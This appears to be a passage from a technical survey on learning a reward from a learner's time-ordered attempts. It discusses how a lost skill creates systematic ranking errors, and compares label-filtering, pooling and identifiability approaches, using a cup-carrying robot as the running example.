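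As of 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that makes a learner lose one skill, orders its attempts by time and then measures that skill's weight in the learned reward. The theory of learning from a learner doesn't cover this case either, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a learner whose regret becomes negligible over time or whose policy converges to an optimal one, and neither kind can permanently lose a skill that matters to the reward.

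Existing methods are enough to compare systematic and random ordering errors in the cup task. A researcher could save a robot's policies during training, make the later ones spill more by a known amount, and fit one reward to the order given by the timestamps. A second reward would be fitted to the same attempts with an equal share of wrong labels, but chosen at random, and a third to their true order. The researcher could then measure how much each reward penalises spilling by comparing its scores on pairs of attempts that differ only in spilling. Without the third reward, the researcher would attribute to the wrong labels any distortion caused by the learner's history, which can distort the reward even when every label is correct.

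## Detecting and correcting ordering errors

An observer who suspects that some timestamps rank attempts wrongly doesn't know which ones. To find them, it has to check each label against something else, such as the reward learned so far, the other labels, or a separate judgement of the attempts. The errors it can catch depend on which of these it uses.

### Filtering labels with the learned reward

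*RIME*, the filtering algorithm used in most of the tests with structured errors, checks labels against the reward model it is training. It relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn patterns that hold across many examples before they memorise exceptions. Early in training, a label with a large loss is therefore more likely to be wrong than one with a small loss.

Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most ρ. The model then gives the correct answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − e^(−ρ) for the wrong answer. The loss on a wrong label is therefore at least

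−ln(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2.

With ρ = 0.1, correct labels have losses of at most 0.1 and wrong labels have losses of at least 2.35, so a threshold between the two separates them perfectly. The algorithm applies this idea as follows:

1. Before it sees any comparisons, it trains the reward model to reproduce a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, so that the model doesn't start from random weights.
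2. At each update, it calculates the loss on every label and keeps the labels below a threshold. The threshold is the bound above, with ρ set to the largest loss among the labels it kept last time, plus a margin. The margin starts at three standard deviations of the losses and shrinks to one. It leaves room for correct labels on behaviour that the model hasn't seen before.
3. It reverses any label with a loss above 6.9, which means that the model gives the label less than one chance in a thousand.
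4. It ignores the labels in between and trains on the rest.

Checking labels against a fitted reward works well when the errors are random. If software swaps 30 per cent of a perfect judge's answers at random, a reward fitted to enough of the resulting labels usually still orders the pairs correctly. The labels that contradict it are then exactly the wrong ones. Dropping them leaves clean data, and reversing them also keeps those comparisons.

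Systematic errors can also make 30 per cent of the labels wrong, as in the earlier mixture of learners where 60 per cent of the labels count skill B backwards. The fitted reward then weights A and B in the ratio 1:−0.2 instead of the true 1:1. Dropping every label that contradicts this reward lowers the share of wrong labels from 30 to 25 per cent, but refitting with a linear loss on the remaining labels gives exactly the same ratio. When skill differences are normally distributed, the labelled winners' average lead in each skill is proportional to the fitted weights among the labels that agree with the reward, and also among those that contradict it, but with the sign reversed. Removing the contradicting labels therefore changes only the scale of the fitted weights.

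Dropping or reversing only the labels that strongly contradict the predictions makes the ratio worse. If the threshold is a predicted gap of more than one standard deviation, about five in six of the selected labels are correct, because they come from pairs in which B decided the outcome. Dropping them moves the weight of B from −0.2 to −0.24, and reversing them moves it to −0.27. If the reward can fit every label, as in the four-checkpoint history with two wrong labels out of six, no labels contradict the predictions.

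The published results for uniform error are strong. The table compares the algorithm with PEBBLE, the method it builds on, averaged over five error rates up to 30 per cent with ten runs each:

| Task | Without the filter (PEBBLE) | With the filter (RIME) |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, return | 692 | 838 |
| HalfCheetah, return | 605 | 602 |
| Quadruped, return | 209 | 416 |
| Button Press, success | 50% | 86% |
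| Sweep Into, success | 19% | 52% |
| Hammer, success | 26% | 42% |

In Button Press at a flip rate of 30 per cent, the full algorithm succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Success fell to 65 per cent without the initial training on unfamiliar states, 51 per cent without the reversals, and 35 per cent without the threshold for keeping labels. Halving the number of comparisons to 10,000 cut the full algorithm's success from 80 to 39 per cent.

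There is some evidence that the algorithm also helps when errors are not uniform. With the short-sighted teacher from the B-Pref benchmark, it scored 952 in Walker, compared with 763 for PEBBLE. The researchers also asked five students with no knowledge of robotics to compare attempts at a backflip. Nearly 40 per cent of their answers disagreed with a reward written by experts, yet the simulated robot learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 comparisons. This is encouraging, but the researchers did not report which comparisons the students got wrong, and some students may have had a different idea of a good backflip.

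Li and colleagues tested the filter's weak point by flipping the labels of pairs that the reward model already ranked wrongly, so that the wrong labels had a small loss. In HalfCheetah at an error rate of 40 per cent, the return was 26, compared with 309 under uniform error. In Quadruped at 30 per cent, it was 85, compared with 313. In Walker, however, these flips did less harm than uniform ones at all four error rates. The researchers call this kind of noise hypothetical because they had to know the true reward to create it. A lost skill could produce similar errors without anyone planning them, once the model has learned to rank attempts that lack the skill higher.

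### Three models and a few demonstrations

A model that filters its own training data can reinforce its own mistakes. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains three reward models at once. In each batch, it selects the 60 per cent of labels on which each model has the smallest loss and uses them to train the next model in a cycle. The models start from different random weights and receive the data in different orders, so their early mistakes differ.

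This helps if the mistakes come from chance differences between the models. In the Hammer task, with 40 per cent of labels flipped at random, about 80 per cent of the selected labels were correct. The cycle also led to higher success than letting each model select its own data. But if the error is in the labels themselves, all three models learn it. In the mixture of learners above, each would give B a weight of about −0.2 and pass on labels that agree with that weight.

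The method also trains the policy to imitate one to three expert demonstrations, both before and while it trains on the learned reward. In Button Press with 40 per cent random flips, PEBBLE failed completely, the three models alone raised success to about 40 per cent, and adding a single demonstration raised it to about 90 per cent. A demonstration of a steady hand could stop the cup robot from spilling in situations like those demonstrated. It wouldn't correct the learned reward, however, because Huang and colleagues use demonstrations only to train the policy.

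They also used labels from Gemini-1.5-Flash, which compared images of the attempts. In Drawer Open, 36.4 per cent of these labels were wrong, and the method still succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. In the other two tasks, up to half the labels were wrong and the method performed poorly. Li and colleagues could not include the method in their tests with structured errors because its code was not public.

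### What the preferred attempts have in common

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (SARA) puts all the winners in one set and all the losers in another, discarding which winner was paired with which loser. It trains a network to produce similar codes for random subsets of the same set and different codes for subsets of different sets. The reward at each step is the similarity between the code for the attempt so far and the code for all the winners.

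The method assumes that the winners as a group still show a recognisable pattern, even if some of them don't belong there. Random flips weaken the pattern without replacing it. Flipping 20 per cent of human labels for a simulated hopper lowered the method's score only from 84.7 to 82.9, while the score of a method based on the Bradley-Terry model fell from 74.5 to 49.8. The paper reports no test with errors that favour a particular feature.

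A lost skill creates a distinct pattern in the pairs. For example, the cup robot begins to spill at checkpoint 10 of 12. If timestamps decide the winner and loser of every pair, attempts with extra spilling make up 45 per cent of the winners and 5 per cent of the losers. The learned similarity is then likely to reward extra spilling, because it is one of the clearest marks of a winner.

Treating the winners as a standard causes a similar problem when the observer checks a finished reward. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues construct a sequence of policies that moves from the behaviour in the losing attempts towards the behaviour in the winning ones, then measure how closely a candidate reward reproduces the order of that sequence. The policies are guaranteed to improve only if the winning attempts come from an optimal expert. If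 the spilling robot's attempts were ordered by timestamp, the sequence would tend towards more spilling, and a reward that favours spilling could pass the test.

### Treating errors as rare outliers

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give every pair i its own correction δᵢ and fit the corrections together with the reward. The loss on a pair is

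−log σ(gᵢ + δᵢ) + λ|δᵢ|,

where gᵢ is the predicted gap in favour of the labelled winner. A large correction can explain away a label that the reward contradicts, but the penalty λ makes corrections costly. For a fixed reward, the best correction is log(1/λ − 1) − gᵢ if that is positive, and zero otherwise.

Substituting this back into the loss limits the size of each label's gradient, taken with respect to the predicted gap, to λ. Every label with a predicted gap below log(1/λ − 1) has a gradient of this size, however strongly the reward contradicts the label. At λ = 0.1, the limit is 0.1, compared with almost 1 under the ordinary logistic loss.

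The limit prevents a few absurd labels from dominating the fit, but it treats random and systematic errors alike. In the earlier example of a hundred robots with three attempts, 40 per cent of the robots lose a skill, and the logistic loss wrongly ranks the slow, steady attempt above the fast, steady one. With λ = 0.1, the new loss makes the same error, by a margin of 0.52.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the reward can be recovered if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the total number of labels. Their bound on the squared error is proportional to (s + k)/n, where s is the number of corrupted labels, k is the number of separate rewards to estimate and n is the total number of labels. If a constant fraction of the labels is wrong, s/n doesn't shrink as n grows, so the theorem doesn't guarantee recovery, whether the errors are random or systematic.

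The method can still help at constant error rates. In three simulated locomotion tasks, it gave a higher average return than the ordinary loss in all but one setting, although the results often overlapped. With the most careless judge, it raised the return in HalfCheetah from 79 to 89 per cent of the return achieved with the true reward. When Bukharin and colleagues instead flipped the clearest quarter of the pairs, the return rose only from 9 to 21 per cent.

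### Dropping pairs that are close in time

None of these methods uses the fact that the labels come from a learner. An observer who does can see that fluctuations mostly reverse attempts made shortly after one another, and can drop those pairs. With 12 checkpoints, keeping only pairs at least four checkpoints apart leaves 36 of the 66:

| | All pairs | At least 4 checkpoints apart |
|---|---|---|
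| Wrong labels, fluctuating robot | 13% | 3% |
| Wrong labels, robot that begins to spill | 14% | 8% |
| Labels that favour the attempt with more spilling, same robot | 41% | 58% |
| Fitted weight of steadiness relative to speed, same robot | −0.42 | −0.41 |

The last row uses a linear loss and measures both skills in points of true reward, so the correct weight is 1. For the fluctuating robot, the remedy removes most of the errors. For the robot that begins to spill, it removes six of the nine wrong labels but hardly changes the learned reward. Most of the remaining pairs compare an attempt from before the drop with one from after it, and their labels favour spilling even when they are correct.

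If the observer knew when the robot lost the skill, it could compare attempts only within the period before the loss or within the period after it. All 39 remaining labels would then be correct. But attempts within each period don't differ in steadiness, so the observer couldn't learn the weight of steadiness from these labels.

### Pooling several learners

Using many learners helps if they lose different skills. Suppose there are ten equally valuable skills, and each learner loses one at random, so that ordering its trajectories by timestamp reverses the order for that skill. For each skill, 90 per cent of the learners then give the correct order and 10 per cent give the reverse. The average lead of the labelled winners falls by a fifth for every skill, so pooling reduces the systematic errors to a loss of scale, and the ratios between the weights stay correct. If all the learners lose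 the same skill, its weight stays negative no matter how many learners the observer adds.

Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, prove a more general result about combining rankings from different raters. Like the earlier method of counting wrong pairs, theirs chooses the order that agrees with the most comparisons. With enough comparisons, the share of pairs in the wrong order approaches zero, provided that every rater is more likely to rank each pair correctly than incorrectly. The raters can otherwise differ in any way, and the result doesn't require the observer to compare all pairs equally often. (In practice, Zhang and Chen search for the best order only approximately.)

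If each learner counts as a rater, a shared regression breaks this condition. Learners trained with the same algorithm on the same tasks in the same order may well lose the same skill, so the observer would do better to vary the learning algorithms and task order than to repeat one training run many times.

### Scoring skills separately

Measuring each skill separately makes a regression visible. Suppose the observer records five attempts per checkpoint and measures the spillage in each. If the spill penalty varies between attempts with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two checkpoint averages has a standard deviation of 1.3. A regression of 4.5 points would then stand out, even if faster movement kept the total return rising.

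The measurement shows that the robot spills more but not whether spilling matters. An observer who knows that spilling is never desirable can constrain the reward so that it never favours spilling. In the history recorded from the second checkpoint onwards, this constraint changes the learned ratio of A to B from 2:−1 to 1:0. The robot would no longer gain anything by tipping the cup, but it would still have no reason to hold the cup level.

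Comparisons in which only one skill differs can restore that skill's weight, as shown earlier. If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, these comparisons also show how large the weight should be. Suppose the judge prefers an attempt that is one unit faster 73 per cent of the time, and one that is one unit steadier 88 per cent of the time. The log-odds are about 1 and 2, so a unit of steadiness is worth about twice as much as a unit of speed. This estimate is valid only if the judge is equally careful about both skills. A judge who overlooks small spills will choose the steadier attempt less often, which makes steadiness seem less valuable than it is.

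### Why the order alone isn't enough

All the remedies that work for a shared regression add something to the timestamps. The following argument explains why this is necessary:

1. The observer has only the recorded attempts and the order in which the learner made them.
2. Two learners with different rewards can produce the same recording. One values skills A and B equally but loses B while practising A. The other values only A and lets B decline. Both produce attempts with skill levels of (1, 3), (3, 2) and (5, 1), in that order.
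3. A given loss and training procedure use only the recording, so they produce the same reward for both learners.
4. The two true rewards call for different policies. With 100 hours of practice to divide, as in the earlier example, the learner who values both skills should spend 50 hours on each, while the other should spend all 100 on A.

The learned reward must therefore be wrong for at least one of the learners. A different loss can change which learner it is wrong for, but more recordings of the same kind won't correct the error.

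The second premise is the easiest to dispute. A robot that still values a steady hand might slow down after a spill or try to level the cup, and a robot that doesn't care would do neither. If the recordings contain such behaviour, the two learners can be told apart. But to interpret the behaviour as an attempt to avoid spilling, an observer must assume something about how the robot's actions relate to its aims, an assumption that time-based ordering doesn't require.

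An observer who can't identify the reward may still be able to hedge. If these two learners are the only possibilities, the observer can give A and B weights of 1 and 0.41. The trained robot then spends 85 hours on A and 15 on B, and achieves 92 per cent of the best possible result under either true reward. The hedge works because there are so few possible rewards.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees the policy p(R) and wants to recover R. If the planner can be anything, every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner maps the one to the other.

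Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so an agent that competently pursues R behaves exactly like one that has reward −R but mistakenly pursues its negative.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity doesn't rule out the second description, because adding two minus signs makes it barely any longer. Some absurd descriptions are even simpler than the sensible one, such as that the agent wants nothing and just follows its policy. (How simple a description is depends on the programming language, so the argument assumes a reasonable one.) The observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that no amount of observed behaviour can establish.

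The argument concerns a single policy that the observer knows completely, but it also applies to a learner if the planner describes how the policy changes. A learner that improves under R looks the same as one that deteriorates under −R. This ambiguity has the same form as the earlier one between a flip rate of 15 per cent and a flip rate of 85 per cent with the reward reversed. Assuming that every flip rate is below one half removes the earlier ambiguity, and is therefore a normative assumption.

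The same assumption, that flip rates are below one half, can lead to the wrong reward when a learner has lost a skill. Nine of the spilling robot's pairs are in the wrong order by timestamp, and the flip rate in those pairs is 100 per cent. An observer who makes the assumption will conclude that the later attempts in these pairs are better, and that the robot has little reason to avoid spilling. The guarantees of the symmetric losses discussed earlier also depend on this assumption, so they do not apply here.

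### What modest assumptions can restore

The argument rules out inference without assumptions, but observers usually know something about the learner. An engineer may know that training on one task tends to damage performance on others, or that the practice schedule dropped a task halfway through. Either fact makes a lost skill a more plausible explanation than a change in the learner's goals.

In the example with four checkpoints, the observer might assume that gaining a skill is evidence of its value, but that losing one is not evidence against it. The observer would then keep only pairs in which neither skill declined. The skill levels were (0, 0), (1, 3), (3, 2) and (5, 1), so three pairs remain, each comparing the first checkpoint with a later one. The weight of B relative to A rises from 0.12 to 0.67 with a linear loss, and from 0.25 to 2 with the logistic loss and long training. The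 true value is 1, so the assumption gives B a substantial weight but does not determine it exactly. If the learner valued only A, the assumption would make the learned reward worse. If the recording began at the second checkpoint, no pairs would remain.

*Human irrationality* (2021) suggests that even a rough model of how an agent errs may be useful. In random decision problems and simulated driving, assuming that people's errors were random when they were systematic led to very poor inference. Knowing only the type of irrationality, such as short-sightedness, often gave much better results, even when the assumed degree was wrong.

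Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how error in the model of a person affects the learned reward. They measure the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model assigns exactly the right probabilities to the person's choices and grows as the two sets of probabilities diverge. They first show that when actions are continuous, a model can be almost perfect in every situation and still lead to a badly wrong reward. However, the proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which real biases are unlikely to do.

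Their second result requires the log-probability of each action to be strongly concave in the reward's parameters. This means that the log-probability curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c as the parameters change. If θ* is the true set of parameters and θ̂ the inferred one, then on average

‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D,

where D is the average divergence between the model and the person in the situations that the person encounters. Halving the model's error then halves the bound on the squared error of the reward. In grid worlds and a lunar landing game, with simulated biases and with data from real people, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

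This supports the idea that an approximate model of skill loss could be useful, but Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single reward. For a learner who has lost a skill, the observer must first add enough information or assumptions for the data to do so.

Hong and colleagues study choices between actions, but in a similar bound for comparisons between attempts, the constant c would depend on how much the attempts differ in each skill. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the curvature in the direction of B's weight, and therefore c, is at most b²/4, where b is the difference in B. The factor 2/c is then at least 8 when the attempts differ by one unit in B, and at least 800 when they differ by a tenth of a unit. With a difference that small, even a small error in the model of the learner could allow a large error in B's weight.
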